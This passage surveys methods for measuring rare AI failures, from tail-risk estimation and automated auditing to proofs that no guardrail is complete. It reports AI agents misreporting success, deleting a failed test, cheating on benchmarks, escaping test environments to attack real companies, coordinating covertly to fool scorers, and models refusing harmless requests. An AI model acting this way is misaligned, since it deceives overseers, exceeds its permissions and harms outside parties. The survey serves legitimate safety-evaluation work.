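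Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, found faults in both approaches on the same small models. Importance sampling often found no triggering input for the rarest outputs and so estimated their probability as zero. The recombined signals tended to give estimates that were too high. Parulekar and Liu's own method reaches a rare event through a series of less rare ones, starting each stage from the samples that got furthest in the previous one. It often scored better than the others when high and low estimates were penalised about equally. When low estimates were penalised much more heavily, the upward bias of the recombined signals became an advantage, so a developer checking for catastrophes might reasonably prefer them.

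### Measuring each query more cheaply

Jones and colleagues relied on fixed sentences largely because sampling thousands of answers to every query takes a lot of computation. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) instead applies importance sampling to the answers. The method alters a model's internal signals to make it less safe, samples from the altered version, and corrects for the difference. It needed 10 to 20 times fewer samples than random sampling, but it requires access to the model's parameters, which outside testers of commercial models rarely have.

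Angell and colleagues found that testing one answer per request can miss most of the requests that a model sometimes answers harmfully. Llama-3.1-8B, a small open model, gave harmful answers to 1.6% of 313 forbidden requests when it answered each one once with its most likely words. With 10,000 sampled answers per request, 74% of the requests produced at least one harmful answer. Ordinary rewording also changed the probability of a harmful answer enormously. For one request to another model, the most harmful of 25 rewordings raised the estimated probability from about 5 in a trillion to 1.5 in a thousand.

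The overall distribution was steadier. Using 30% of their reworded requests, Angell and colleagues accurately predicted the highest risk among the other 70%. This supports the idea that frequencies can be predictable when individual cases are not, but the test was easy. They split the rewordings at random, so nearly every request would have had versions in both groups, and the second group was only a little more than twice as large as the first.

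Pernice and Aranguri, in *Predicting rare LLM failures with 30× fewer rollouts*, blend a model with a version that has lost its ability to refuse. They measure how often the blends comply with a harmful request and extend the trend back to the original model. They needed up to 30 times fewer samples than random sampling to distinguish requests that never work from those that work at least once in 100,000 tries. They also suggest that the straight lines found by Jones and colleagues may reflect variation among the prompts in a dataset more than the model's behavior. If so, a line fitted to one collection of prompts may not fit another.

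In *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models*, Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues (2026) used only models' replies to estimate how often 12 models would behave wastefully, such as by giving extremely long answers. The estimates varied substantially with the source of the prompts. Eshra and colleagues therefore present them as a way to compare models under fixed conditions and warn against reading them as rates in real use.

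### Borrowing queries from real conversations

A developer can get more realistic queries from its own records of past conversations. OpenAI's *Predicting model behavior before release by simulating deployment* (2026) describes replaying these conversations to a new model before release to see how it responds. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* reports that, in a study of GPT-5.4, this method was right 92% of the time about whether a type of bad behaviour would become more or less common, counting only types whose rate changed by at least a factor of 1.5.

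Eshra and colleagues note that estimates from replaying conversations become less precise as events become rarer, which is the usual limit of direct counting. A developer could estimate the rates of rarer events by fitting a line to the highest-scoring conversations, and Jones and colleagues suggest building test sets from past usage for this purpose. This would work best for ordinary users, whose requests change slowly. The records come from before the release, so they can't contain attacks that people invent for the new model.

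## How testers choose what to probe

Jones and colleagues could forecast dangerous answers only for the 19 questions they had chosen in advance. Testers must make a choice like this before any test, and if no known pattern shows where failures are likely, they need another basis for it. Google's team, for example, built its exam of easy questions from mistakes that people had posted online. Other testers choose based on the harm a failure would do, how people use the system, or quirks in its training data. Some leave much of the choice to another AI model.

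### Severity, everyday use and past failures

Testers who go by severity look first where a failure would do the most harm, even if it is unlikely. A failure that is a thousand times rarer than another but a million times more harmful has a thousand times the expected harm, so it deserves more of the budget. Gray Swan's *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, a public record of safety tests that the security company launched in December 2026, covers nine areas of risk, four of which Gray Swan classes as catastrophic: chemical weapons, biological weapons, harmful manipulation and loss of control. In its chemical weapons tests, a single jailbreak attempt had a 1.4% chance of success against GPT-6.2 Astra and a 5.7% chance against Gemini 4 Neon.

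This rule works only for harms someone has thought of. Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026), in *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, report that most organisations don't systematically list the ways people might misuse their systems. The paper also calls methods for anticipating misuse immature, because what a leading model can do depends on its prompt, its tools and the other software it works with.

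Developers can also test what people do most often. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding-agent sessions. Agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of sessions and evaded monitoring in about 2%. One agent deleted a test that it had failed to convert to a new format, then reported that the conversion was complete.

By the rule of three, a kind of failure that never appeared in these sessions could still occur in one of every 2,900 sessions. The sessions came from one public collection and from the traffic of Transluce, the research organisation that ran the study, so the rates may differ for other users.

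The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) based pre-release tests of GPT-6 Astra on past failures. In several incidents earlier in 2026, AI agents told only to complete a cybersecurity exercise had attacked real systems outside it. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra performs unsanctioned supply-chain attacks in simulations* (2026) describes similar exercises in which language models simulated all the computer systems, so no real attack could occur. GPT-6 Astra attempted unauthorised attacks more often than GPT-5.6 Sol and GPT-5.5, and created fake identities to deceive software developers. AISI had switched off the filters that normally block such activity, so the tests did not measure how often an attack would get past them.

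Testers learn more from rebuilding the situation in which a model failed than from rerunning one recorded input, because the model can fail in ways that differ from the original incident. But this method covers only situations that resemble past incidents, and the Go program KataGo kept losing to new attacks after its developer had patched the old ones.

### Habits learned from quirks in training data

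Companies turn a raw language model into an assistant through post-training, which uses many collections of example conversations. Developers build each collection to teach one thing, such as writing code or refusing dangerous requests, but it may also contain accidental patterns. In *Chunky Post-Training*, Murray, Qi and colleagues (2026) studied what happens when models learn those patterns. When they asked Claude Haiku 4.5 "Is 5+8=13?", it replied that this was incorrect and that the correct answer was 5+8=13. Although the model had the right sum, something about the form of the question triggered a habit of contradicting the user.

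To look for such habits, Murray and colleagues built a search tool called SURF. A tester first describes the unwanted behaviour in words, for example contradicting a user who is right. The search then runs in rounds:

1. Draw up to five features from a long list, such as "the question is about science" or "the question restricts the format of the answer". The list came from the questions in one openly available post-training collection.
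2. Have a language model write a prompt that has all the chosen features. A round usually produces 360 prompts.
3. Send the prompts to the model under test, and have another model score each answer from 0 to 100. A score above 70 means a clear failure.
4. Keep the highest-scoring prompts found so far. Give each feature a weight equal to the total score of the kept prompts that have it, and use these weights to draw features for the next round.

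SURF needs only a model's replies, so Murray and colleagues could use it on commercial models. They usually ran 15 searches in parallel, because separate searches settled on different features. For each case, the table gives the share of the 75 final prompts that produced the unwanted behaviour.

| Unwanted behaviour | Claude Haiku 4.5 | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | Claude Opus 4.5 | GPT-5.1 | Gemini 3 | Grok 4.1 mini | Tülu 3 |
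|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusing a harmless request | 100% | 100% | 1% | 100% | 13% | 100% | 97% |
| Ignoring a user's distress or other needs | 12% | 91% | 39% | 63% | 88% | 60% | 100% |
| Wrongly contradicting the user | 52% | 39% | 9% | 23% | 12% | 13% | 85% |
| Unneeded code | 28% | 15% | 32% | 0% | 12% | 4% | 47% |
| Unneeded mathematics | 0% | 0% | 0% | 4% | 8% | 24% | 13% |

GPT-5.1 refused all 75 of the searches' final prompts without justification, but at the usual settings the searches write tens of thousands of prompts in total. A high figure therefore shows that a tester can find many such failures, not how often ordinary users would meet them. A low figure is harder to interpret. Murray and colleagues accept that the search may have been worse at finding misplaced mathematics.

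A search this large could also turn up flukes. To check, the team took the top 45 prompts from each of nine searches, reworded each prompt in 20 ways that kept its substance, and collected 100 answers to every rewording. Except in the mathematics search, average failure rates were generally in the tens of percent, only slightly lower than with the original wording.

In Google's exam, by contrast, a model that failed one prompt usually solved the three variations on it. The way each team chose its prompts may explain the difference. SURF favours features that cause failures in many prompts, so it tends to find failures that share a pattern, whereas Google's team started from individual mistakes.

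Even when a failure persists across most rewordings of a question, it can be hard to predict which rewordings will avoid it. Claude Haiku 4.5 wrongly answered no in all 20 tries when asked "Is it correct that 2+5=7?", but never when asked "Is it true that 2+5=7?" Murray and colleagues tried dozens of versions and found no clear rule for which ones the model got wrong.

The researchers had more success explaining where habits came from. A second tool, TURF, looks for training answers that resemble a bad answer and identifies features their questions share. They used it on Tülu 3, whose developers at the Allen Institute for AI published all its training data. The model tended to write code when a question used formal language. In the training data, the word "elucidate" appeared about 2,000 times, and 85% of those uses were in a single collection of coding problems.

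Another training set included about 250 questions with false premises, such as "When did James Watt invent the aeroplane?", and answers that corrected them. The model trained on it wrongly denied that Benjamin Franklin invented the lightning rod. Murray and colleagues then trained versions with fewer of these examples, or with added questions about real inventions. Both changes made the false denials less common, which is good evidence that the data caused them. The models still rejected more than 90% of the false claims.

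A failure that looks random to a user may follow a pattern that the developer can find in the training data. Outsiders can't do this for most commercial models, because the training data is secret. Even developers can't predict everything from the data. Further training strengthened some of Tülu 3's habits and weakened others, and Murray and colleagues found no simple way to predict which.

Their results also cover only single exchanges, mostly without a system prompt. When the team added Anthropic's published Claude system prompts, the failures were much less common but did not disappear.

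### Using one model to test another

In 2025 Anthropic released two tools, Petri and Bloom, that automate more of a tester's work. With Petri, people write a short starting instruction, for example to find out whether a model would help its employer hide a fraud. An auditor model invents the details, plays the users and the software, and adapts to the replies of the model being tested. A judge model then reads the conversation and scores it for deception and other bad behaviour. Anthropic's first study used 111 starting instructions on 14 models.

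Bloom takes a description of one behaviour and generates many scenarios that might bring it out, so it is better suited than Petri to estimating how common a known behaviour is. Petri can look for many behaviours at once. Anthropic used Bloom to test 16 models for four behaviours, including sabotage and going along with a user's delusions, with 100 scenarios for each.

People still decide what these tools look for. Murray and colleagues suggest that tools that start from written scenarios may explore less widely than SURF, though SURF also needs someone to describe the failure first. Automation lets testers try many more situations for the same money, but they may never search for a harm that nobody has described.

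Judges also make mistakes. Anthropic compared scores from several candidate judges for Bloom with human scores on the same 40 conversations. The best judge's scores correlated with the human scores at 0.86, and the runner-up's at 0.75. A judge this good can help compare models but still be wrong about a particular conversation.

Even a small error rate in the judge matters when real failures are rare. If one answer in a thousand is a real failure, and the judge catches every one but also flags 1% of the good answers, about ten out of eleven flagged answers will be false alarms. A search that keeps the highest-scoring answers can make this worse by selecting the judge's mistakes, so testers need to read the results themselves.

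Judges and human reviewers can also miss failures. In *Every Model Cheats*, Kouremetis (2026) mentions two earlier audits of a cybersecurity benchmark, one that found cheating in 0.3% of records and another that found it in 3.4% of successful runs. Kouremetis audited 1,518 new runs individually and found cheating, such as looking up published solutions, in 37.1% of successful runs under ordinary instructions. The audits covered different models and did not all count the same thing, so missed cases may explain only part of the gap.

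Asking a model whether it cheated is not a reliable check. In AISI's cybersecurity tests, models did not always admit to attempted cheating, and they described it as wrong less than half the time. *Hack-Verifiable Terminal Bench* (Efroni, 2026) plants shortcuts in its tasks and uses a program to detect when an agent takes one, so the check does not rely on anyone's judgement. The program reliably counts uses of the planted shortcuts, but an agent may find others that it does not count.

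### What a cheating rate covers

Fixed scenarios make models easier to compare, because every model faces the same tasks. Gray Swan's test of reward hacking, or cheating to complete a task, uses 25 scenarios. Faisal (2026), in *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals*, reports that the scenarios span 11 simulated environments and that Gray Swan repeats each variant five times. An agent cheats if it tampers with the scoring, reaches the goal in a way that defeats its purpose, or crosses a boundary it should respect. In one scenario, an agent that had to free space in shared storage deleted a large file that another team was still using.

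GPT-6.2 Astra had the lowest rate of the 20 models, at 0.8%. Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5 both scored 4.1%, Grok 4.7 scored 50.9%, and Gemini 3.8 Flash had the highest rate, at 62.8%. The difference between the lowest and highest rates is far too large to be chance, but small differences mean little because the confidence intervals are wide. The interval for Claude Opus 5.5, for example, runs from 1.2% to 7.8%.

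Each figure is an average over the 25 scenarios, so a model that cheated in every run of one scenario and never in the others would score only 4%. A company whose work resembled that scenario couldn't see that risk from the average, so the results for each environment, which Gray Swan also publishes, may be more useful to it. Gray Swan keeps the test items private so that developers can't train on them, which makes a low score more credible.

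The rates also depend on the type of task. According to The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated*, AISI ran each model 475 times on cybersecurity tasks and found cheating rates of 14.1% for GPT-5.4, 11.4% for GPT-5.5 and 12.6% for GPT-5.6 Sol. These figures come from older models and different tasks, so they can't be used to check OpenAI's low rates on the tracker.

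The wording of the instructions can matter even more. In *Reward-Hacking is potentially ill-defined*, Hoang (2026) told OpenAI's Astra that a chess game would test its ability. Astra used a chess engine in all 20 games and didn't mention this in its final reports. Hoang then added a definition that limited "your own ability" to the model's knowledge and reasoning, and Astra used the engine in none of five games.

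Hoang argues that the first instruction was ambiguous, since a model trained to use tools might reasonably treat them as part of its ability. That is a fair objection to calling the behaviour cheating, but the silence about the engine is harder to excuse. Five games without cheating are also weak evidence, because they rule out only cheating rates above about 45%.

Agents may behave differently in a group. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments with six leading models and about 20,000 agents. Agents that rarely cheated alone usually cheated after seeing a teammate do it, and 94% cheated if the teammate's work had been accepted. Most agents copied a cheat even when it was labelled "rejected". In networks of 256 agents, 44% of those with a cheating neighbour cheated, compared with 2% of the others. A company that plans to run agents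 in teams therefore can't rely on a low cheating rate from agents working alone.

### Estimating what a search has missed

Testers who have found many failures can use the Good–Turing rule to estimate what share of the next ones will be of a new kind. Suppose a search finds 200 failures, the testers sort them into 30 kinds, and 12 of those kinds appear only once. The rule estimates that 12/200, or 6%, of further failures from the same search will be of a kind not yet seen.

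To see why, suppose the testers shuffle the 200 failures and look at the last one. It is a new kind of failure only if none of the other 199 are of the same kind. Twelve of the 200 failures are the only one of their kind, so the chance is 6%.

The algebra gives the same result. Let *p*ᵢ be the share of failures that belong to kind *i*. The chance that this kind appears exactly once among *n* independent failures is *np*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹. Adding this up over all kinds gives the expected number of kinds seen once. Dividing by *n* leaves

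Σ *p*ᵢ(1 − *p*ᵢ)ⁿ⁻¹

This is the probability that the *n*th failure is of a kind not seen in the previous *n* − 1, averaged over all the samples the search might have produced.

The estimate is rough. If five kinds in the example appear exactly twice, a standard formula gives a 95% confidence interval of about 1.5% to 10.5%. The rule also doesn't measure how many kinds are missing or how harmful they are. The missing 6% could be 12 kinds that each account for 0.5% of failures, or 600 that each account for 0.01%. Testers who prioritize severity can't rely much on a low figure, because the worst kind may be among the rarest.

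The rule assumes that further failures come from the same source in the same proportions. If the 200 failures came from short questions, the 6% doesn't apply to long conversations, which may produce kinds of failure that short questions never do. It also doesn't apply to an attacker who uses a different method, since that is in effect a different search.

The proportions can also change within a single search. SURF keeps returning to features that have already worked, so later failures tend to resemble earlier ones. Fewer kinds of failure then appear only once, which makes the estimate too low for a fresh search. Repairs also change the proportions. In Kouremetis's experiment, the strictest instructions against cheating reduced it from 33.0% to 8.5%, but the remaining cheating shifted from web searches towards probing the software that ran the test.

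The estimate also depends on how testers sort the failures. If they group the 12 one-off failures as "other", no kind appears just once and the estimate drops to zero. If they treat every failure as its own kind, the estimate is 100%.

Reward Hacking in the Wild's *Your AIs don't do what you want. This is really bad* collects 3,607 unverified reports of misbehaving agents, which a language model sorted into broad categories. The smallest category listed, hidden backdoors, has 15 reports. Since no listed category has just one report, the rule would predict no new kinds of misbehavior. Yet 43% of the reports are labeled "other misalignment", which is where a new kind would probably end up. The categories overlap, so the rule doesn't strictly apply, but finer categories would clearly give a different prediction.

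Testers can still use the rule to decide when to change methods. If they sort failures into categories chosen in advance, and a search now produces few failures that are the only one in their category, they will probably learn little from continuing it. They could use the rest of the budget on a different search.

### Emergent misalignment and the agent escapes of 2026

In a study published in *Nature* in January 2026, Betley, Warncke and colleagues trained OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant wrote insecure code without telling the user. The trained model also began to misbehave on questions unrelated to code, for example by saying that AI should enslave humans. On eight selected questions, it gave such answers about 20% of the time, while the original model never did. The team called this emergent misalignment. Researchers they surveyed before publication found the result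 very surprising.

Some common rules for choosing tests would have worked better here than others. A tester guided by the training data would have checked the model's code and found security holes, but would have had no obvious reason to ask for its views on humanity. One who prioritized the most severe failures might well have asked. Because the problem appeared 20% of the time, a few dozen general questions would almost certainly have exposed it.

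The effect largely disappeared when the users in the training examples asked for insecure code for a class on computer security. The code was the same, but the assistant was no longer deceiving anyone. Before the experiment, a developer reading the data could easily have missed this difference. Testers now know to ask broad questions after narrow training. Faisal reports that Anthropic found a related effect in August 2026, in models that had learned to cheat during training and went on to misbehave more seriously.

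OpenAI's incidents in 2026 are a different kind of check because they happened in real systems. In July, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test escaped their isolated environment and attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. By Faisal's account, about 1,200 agents that should have had no contact exchanged more than 70,000 messages on an unapproved bulletin board, looking for ways to fool the test's automatic scorer. *More AI agents escaped their tests, OpenAI and UK reveal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI disclosed two more escapes in August. *OpenAI Agents’ Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that Anthropic's agents had also broken out of a test environment and into companies' systems.

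Researchers had already thought of the general danger. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice*, published in February 2026, included escape scenarios in its tests of whether AI agents would copy themselves. Cheating on tests was also a familiar problem. But a test of one agent trying to escape covers only part of what happened in July, when hundreds of agents shared information about how to cheat. Vaid's experiments on how cheating spreads between agents came four months later.

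The agents also escaped during a benchmark that tested their hacking skill rather than containment. The testers relied on the isolated environment to contain the agents. Because capable hackers were attacking that safeguard, it needed adversarial testing too.

Like KataGo's trouble with loops, the risk of agents escaping and cheating included many different cases, and earlier tests had covered only some of them. AISI later added some of the missing cases in its simulations before the release of GPT-6 Astra.

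### Who has a reason to look

In *The Foreseeability Paradox*, Rane argues that people can't foresee harmful AI behaviour by instinct, because AI systems go wrong in ways that humans don't. The companies that build the systems know them best, and with enough time and money they could foresee much more of this behaviour. But Rane thinks they currently have the least incentive to try.

The law may be one reason companies don't test for some harms. Courts often ask whether a defendant knew or should have known of a danger. A company that has never tested for a harm can say it did not know, while one that has tested may have created evidence against itself. Rane wants regulators to require tests and publish the results, and wants courts to judge each party by what it could have foreseen and what it did about it. A company could defend itself by showing, among other things, that independent testers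 had tried the system on a representative sample of its real uses. This would help with ordinary failures, but such a sample will usually include few skilled attackers.

*Chunky Post-Training* supports the claim that developers are best placed to look for faults, since only someone with the training data can trace a model's habit to its source. It is also evidence against the claim that developers have little incentive to look, because several of the researchers work at Anthropic and exposed faults in Anthropic's own models. Companies also have commercial reasons to find faults before their customers do. Most organisations fail to list possible misuses, but this may be because the methods are immature, as Ziosi and colleagues consider them to be, rather than because incentives are weak.

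There is a stronger case that AI companies have little incentive to tell others about the failures they find. Moody (2026) describes an incident in which OpenAI agents took over an old German-language wiki to exchange messages about their tasks, and some impersonated its administrator. OpenAI seems to have known about this many months before it became public. During that time, outside testers could not have used the incident to design tests for other companies' agents.

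Independent testers have less reason to keep quiet about bad results. Gray Swan funds its own public tests and has a written policy on conflicts of interest, though Faisal notes that it also sells private evaluations to AI developers. But a company like Gray Swan normally can't see a commercial model's training data, and it learns about a developer's internal incidents only when the developer discloses them.

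## Proofs that no fixed set of safeguards is complete

Better access would help testers choose what to probe, but they would still try only a tiny share of the possible inputs. Several authors have therefore looked for a proof that no fixed set of safeguards can be complete. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) announced one in June 2026. Its author, NIST scientist Apostol Vassilev, said that there will always be a prompt that can defeat whatever defences a developer builds around an AI system.

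The paper behind the announcement, Vassilev's *Robust AI Security and Alignment* (2026), appeared in the peer-reviewed journal *IEEE Security & Privacy*. It adapts the logician Kurt Gödel's 1931 incompleteness theorem. Gödel showed that for any consistent set of mathematical rules that a machine could check and that is rich enough for arithmetic, some true statements can't be proved from those rules.

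### A statement that no checker can prove

Vassilev treats guardrails as a "checker", a program that receives a statement and a proposed proof and returns 1 only if the statement is true and the proof is valid. A company's policy determines which prompts the guardrails should block.

The argument uses Gregory Chaitin's 1974 version of Gödel's theorem, which concerns the shortest program that can output a given text. A short program can print "ab" half a million times, but a million letters chosen at random usually have no program much shorter than the text itself.

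Vassilev's 2025 preprint gives the proof:

1. Choose a number *n*. Only finitely many programs have a length of *n* bits or less, and each outputs at most one prompt.
2. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, because anyone can lengthen a blocked prompt by adding harmless words. For some blocked prompt *x*, it must therefore be true that every program that outputs *x* is longer than *n* bits.
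3. Write a program that searches through all blocked prompts and all possible proofs. When the checker accepts a proof of this statement for some *x*, the program outputs that *x* and stops.
4. Writing down *n* takes only about log₂ *n* bits, and the rest of the search program has a fixed length. If *n* is large enough, the whole program is shorter than *n* bits.
5. If the search ever succeeded, a program shorter than *n* bits would output *x*, which contradicts the statement it had just found a proof of. The search therefore never succeeds, and the checker can't verify any of these true statements.

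Suppose everything in the search program except *n*, including the checker, takes 1,000,000 bits. If *n* is 1,000,100, writing it down adds 20 bits, so the whole program is 1,000,020 bits long, 80 fewer than *n*. The checker can therefore never prove that any particular blocked prompt needs a program longer than 1,000,100 bits, even though all but finitely many blocked prompts do.

### From description length to harmful prompts

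Vassilev concludes that some adversarial prompts will evade any policy and jailbreak the system, but this doesn't follow from the proof. The unprovable statement concerns the length of the programs that can output a prompt, and a guardrail can block the prompt without that information.

A few lines of code can perfectly enforce a policy that blocks every prompt containing the word "bomb" and allows all others. The policy blocks infinitely many prompts, so Vassilev's theorem applies to it. For nearly all of those prompts, the checker can't prove the statement about program length, but the filter still blocks every one. Since the theorem holds for a policy with a perfect guardrail, it can't imply that every guardrail fails.

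The proof also takes its prompts from the set that the policy "deems unacceptable and blocks", so by definition none of them gets through. A more relevant statement to check is that *x* is an adversarial prompt the policy deems unacceptable. The preprint gives this example elsewhere but doesn't use it in the proof.

A guardrail that refuses everything is an even simpler counterexample to the claim that some prompt will always get through, but Vassilev's preprint excludes it by defining alignment as processing acceptable prompts as well as blocking the rest. The "bomb" filter does both. Its policy is a poor one, because people can ask about explosives without using the word, but Vassilev's theorem doesn't address whether a policy captures what the company cares about.

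Vassilev's informal argument is more persuasive than the proof. The argument is that people can disguise a request in a poem, a rare dialect, a role-play, a picture made of keyboard symbols or a conversation that escalates slowly, and guardrails have to infer the intent behind ambiguous words. The adaptive attacks that broke most published language-model defences support this, but they are evidence only about those particular defences. A finite set of rules can cover infinitely many prompts, as the "bomb" filter does, so the variety of language does not by itself prove that every set of rules has a gap.

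### Prompts that fit in a real model

Real models accept prompts only up to a maximum length, called the context window, so the number of possible prompts is finite. Vassilev offers a second theorem for this situation, whose proof has two cases.

In one case, each blocked prompt is the output of some program of at most *n* bits, so the statement about program length is false for every blocked prompt. Vassilev counts the theorem as satisfied because the checker never verifies a false statement. But the theorem requires a true statement that the checker can't verify, and this case doesn't supply one.

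In the other case, some blocked prompt needs a program longer than *n* bits, and the proof works as before if the search program is shorter than *n* bits. A program can output any prompt by containing a copy of it, so no prompt needs a program much longer than itself. The proof therefore works only if the search program, including the checker, is shorter than the longest prompts.

Suppose the context window holds a million tokens. At Vassilev's estimate of four characters per token and eight bits per character, the longest prompt is about 32 million bits. A safety classifier with a billion parameters, stored at 16 bits each, takes up 16 billion bits, 500 times as many. If that classifier is the checker, there is no true statement for the proof to use.

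### Which policies allow a perfect guard

In *No Perfect Guardrail & No Perfect Guard*, Amer, Kinczel and Long (2026) study guards that read a model's outputs. They call a guard exact if it blocks every forbidden output and passes every permitted one. They prove that if the model can output any finite text, an exact guard exists if and only if the policy is decidable, meaning that some program can always work out whether a given output is forbidden.

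If such a program exists, it can serve as the guard. Conversely, anyone with an exact guard can decide whether an output is forbidden by searching for a prompt that produces it and checking whether the guard blocks it.

If the policy is undecidable, every guard makes infinitely many mistakes. If a guard made only finitely many, a developer could list the corrections in a table, and the guard and the table together would decide the policy. A guard that blocks everything forbidden must therefore also block infinitely many permitted outputs.

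An algorithm can enforce a list of banned phrases, but no algorithm can block exactly the false statements of arithmetic, or exactly the programs that would do something harmful when run. Amer and colleagues extend the result to messages that lead their reader to do harm, but only for an imaginary reader who carries out any encoded program perfectly, with unlimited time and memory. They say this is not a theorem about persuasion. The result also does not settle whether a guard could block exactly the messages that help with weapons, since nobody has defined that harm precisely enough for a proof.

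A guard that can make infinitely many different mistakes may still make them rarely. Amer and colleagues show that, for any fixed source of outputs and any error rate above zero, some guard blocks every forbidden output and wrongly blocks permitted ones less often than that rate. This guard uses a table of correct verdicts for the most likely outputs and blocks everything else. The table exists mathematically, but people may not know how to fill it in.

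A low average error rate doesn't protect against attackers either. Suppose one use in a thousand comes from an attacker who succeeds 10% of the time and does $1 million of damage. The expected loss from attacks is then $100 per use, however well the guard handles ordinary outputs.

Blocking more can also do harm because, as Amer and colleagues point out, a guard may withhold a warning or a remedy. For example, a filter that blocks all discussion of poisons would block advice for a parent whose child has swallowed one. Amer and colleagues recommend replacing a rule such as "never output X", where X depends on meaning, with a tolerated error rate for a stated pattern of use and a stated attacker.

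### Certifying programs before they run

*No finite rulebook can certify every safe program* (Pérez-Acle, 2026) studies a gatekeeper who decides whether to run programs written by an AI assistant. The gatekeeper can read the code but must back each verdict with evidence that a machine can check in finite time. The table shows whether such evidence can exist for every program that breaks a requirement, and whether it can exist for every program that meets it.

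| Requirement | Evidence for every violation? | Evidence for every case of compliance? |
|---|---|---|
| Never perform a forbidden action | Yes | No |
| Publish the same thing whichever of two secrets the program holds | No | No |
| Eventually answer every request | No | No |
| Any of these, judged only on the first *T* steps | Yes | Yes, but checking can take about *T* steps |

Anyone who watches a program perform a forbidden action, such as opening a safe, has proof of a violation. A program that hasn't opened the safe so far may still do so at the next step. The gatekeeper can certify some programs, such as those with no instruction for opening the safe, but not every program that will never open it.

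One of Pérez-Acle's example programs checks the even numbers from 4 upwards and opens the safe if it finds one that is not the sum of two primes. The program is safe only if Goldbach's conjecture is true, which mathematicians had not proved when Pérez-Acle wrote. It ran for a million steps without opening the safe, but that doesn't settle whether it ever will. A gatekeeper who could certify every safe program could also determine whether any program will ever stop, and Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no general method can do this.

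Pérez-Acle also shows how to construct a safe program that a given rulebook can't certify. The program searches for a certificate of its own safety under that rulebook and opens the safe if it finds one. If the rulebook certified the program, the program would open the safe and the certificate would be false. A rulebook that never wrongly certifies a program therefore can't certify this one, so the search never ends and the safe stays closed. The program is only slightly longer than the rulebook.

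This result is in the tradition of Chaitin's theorem, but the unprovable statement is about safety. It shows that a gatekeeper who runs only certified programs would be too cautious and reject a safe one. That rejection would harm nobody, so the theorem doesn't show that an attack will get through.

A time limit makes checking possible, because the gatekeeper can run the program in isolation for that long and see what it does. No method that is always right can be much faster in every case. Someone can write a program that runs the gatekeeper on the program's own code and then does the opposite of what the gatekeeper predicts, so any verdict on that program that arrives well before the limit is wrong. Pérez-Acle tested eight gatekeepers against programs of this kind. Only the one that simulated the program for the full time limit was right, and one that stopped halfway failed every time.

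Limiting a program's memory doesn't solve the problem either. A program with just 100 bits of memory can pass through about 10³⁰ states before repeating one, so checking it completely can take far too long.

Random programs were much easier to judge. Pérez-Acle generated 2.2 million of them, each with 4 to 24 instructions, and 1.6% were unsafe. Among the unsafe programs with 24 instructions, an eight-step test missed 30.2%, a 16-step test missed 2.9% and a 32-step test missed 0.2%. Tests of 128 steps or more missed no unsafe program of any length. Pérez-Acle concludes that the obstacle comes from adversarial programs, not typical ones. Random programs are a poor model of the software that AI agents write, so these rates don't carry over to real systems. But they show that a short test can catch nearly every violation when nobody is trying to evade it, even though no test can work for all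 programs.

Longer tests did not remove every error. For the requirement about secrets, the test rejected some acceptable programs, at most 0.37%, at every limit from 64 to 4,096 steps. At the longest limits, all of these programs published the same endless sequence in both runs but at different speeds, so the two outputs never matched when the test stopped.

In practice, a gatekeeper needs only a checkable list that includes every program it must run and none that it must refuse, so it doesn't have to judge every program. For example, eBPF, a system for running add-on programs in the core of an operating system, accepts only those that it can prove safe. Such a list leaves out some safe programs. Pérez-Acle tested a very crude list on complete sets of tiny model programs, accepting only those that contained no forbidden action. It accepted 71.9% of the safe programs with three states, but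 only 47.3% of those with five.

### Unlimited future situations

In Scientific American's *AI Is Too Unpredictable to Behave According to Human Goals*, the philosopher Marcus Arvan argues that tests cover very few of the endless situations in which people can put a language model. A model might have learned to tell people the truth, or to tell the truth only until it gains power over humanity at midnight on January 1, 2026, and then to lie. Everything researchers observed before that date would fit both rules. Arvan therefore holds that they can't know which rule a model has learned until it misbehaves. That date has passed, but the same argument applies to any future date.

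This is a version of an old problem about learning from experience, and it applies to everything people test. Two theories can fit the same observations without being equally likely. For example, all the evidence that a bridge is sound also fits the theory that it will hold until next week and then collapse. Engineers reject that theory because nothing they know about steel gives them a reason to expect it.

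The possibility that a model will change its behaviour when it gains power is harder to dismiss than a collapse on an arbitrary date. As Arvan notes, models can recognise tests and sometimes deceive people, and a model with hidden goals would have a reason to behave well until it could no longer be stopped. This is a good reason to distrust evidence from tests alone, but it doesn't show that every kind of evidence would fail. Arvan extends the argument to research on models' internal workings, because researchers can examine those workings in only a limited number of situations. Certificates for image classifiers show that evidence can sometimes cover untested inputs, though nobody has a comparable proof that a language model is honest.

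Arvan proposes treating AI systems as societies treat people, with police, military and social practices that reward good behaviour and deter bad behaviour. But a model could respond to rewards and penalties until it gained power and then ignore them, so the argument against trusting safety tests, if it holds, also applies to these remedies.

### Whether unpredictability also hinders attackers

Spelda and Stritecky (2025), in *Unpredictability of AI Alignment Is Not Always Bad for AI Safety*, draw a more hopeful conclusion. They use Littlestone's dimension, which comes from a guessing game. A learner answers a series of yes-or-no questions and finds out after each whether it was right. The correct answers follow one of a known set of rules. The dimension is the number of mistakes even the best learner may have to make. With eight possible rules, the dimension is at most three, because a learner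 who always sides with the majority of the remaining rules eliminates at least half of them with each mistake.

Spelda and Stritecky treat a model's safe responses as the set of rules and each token of a response as a question. Earlier researchers had proved, under a standard assumption about hard computing problems, that no fast method can even approximate the dimension in general. Spelda and Stritecky infer that people who can only send prompts, and don't know the safe responses, can't predict how many mistakes a model will make. They call this "safety symmetry" because it applies to attackers as well as honest users.

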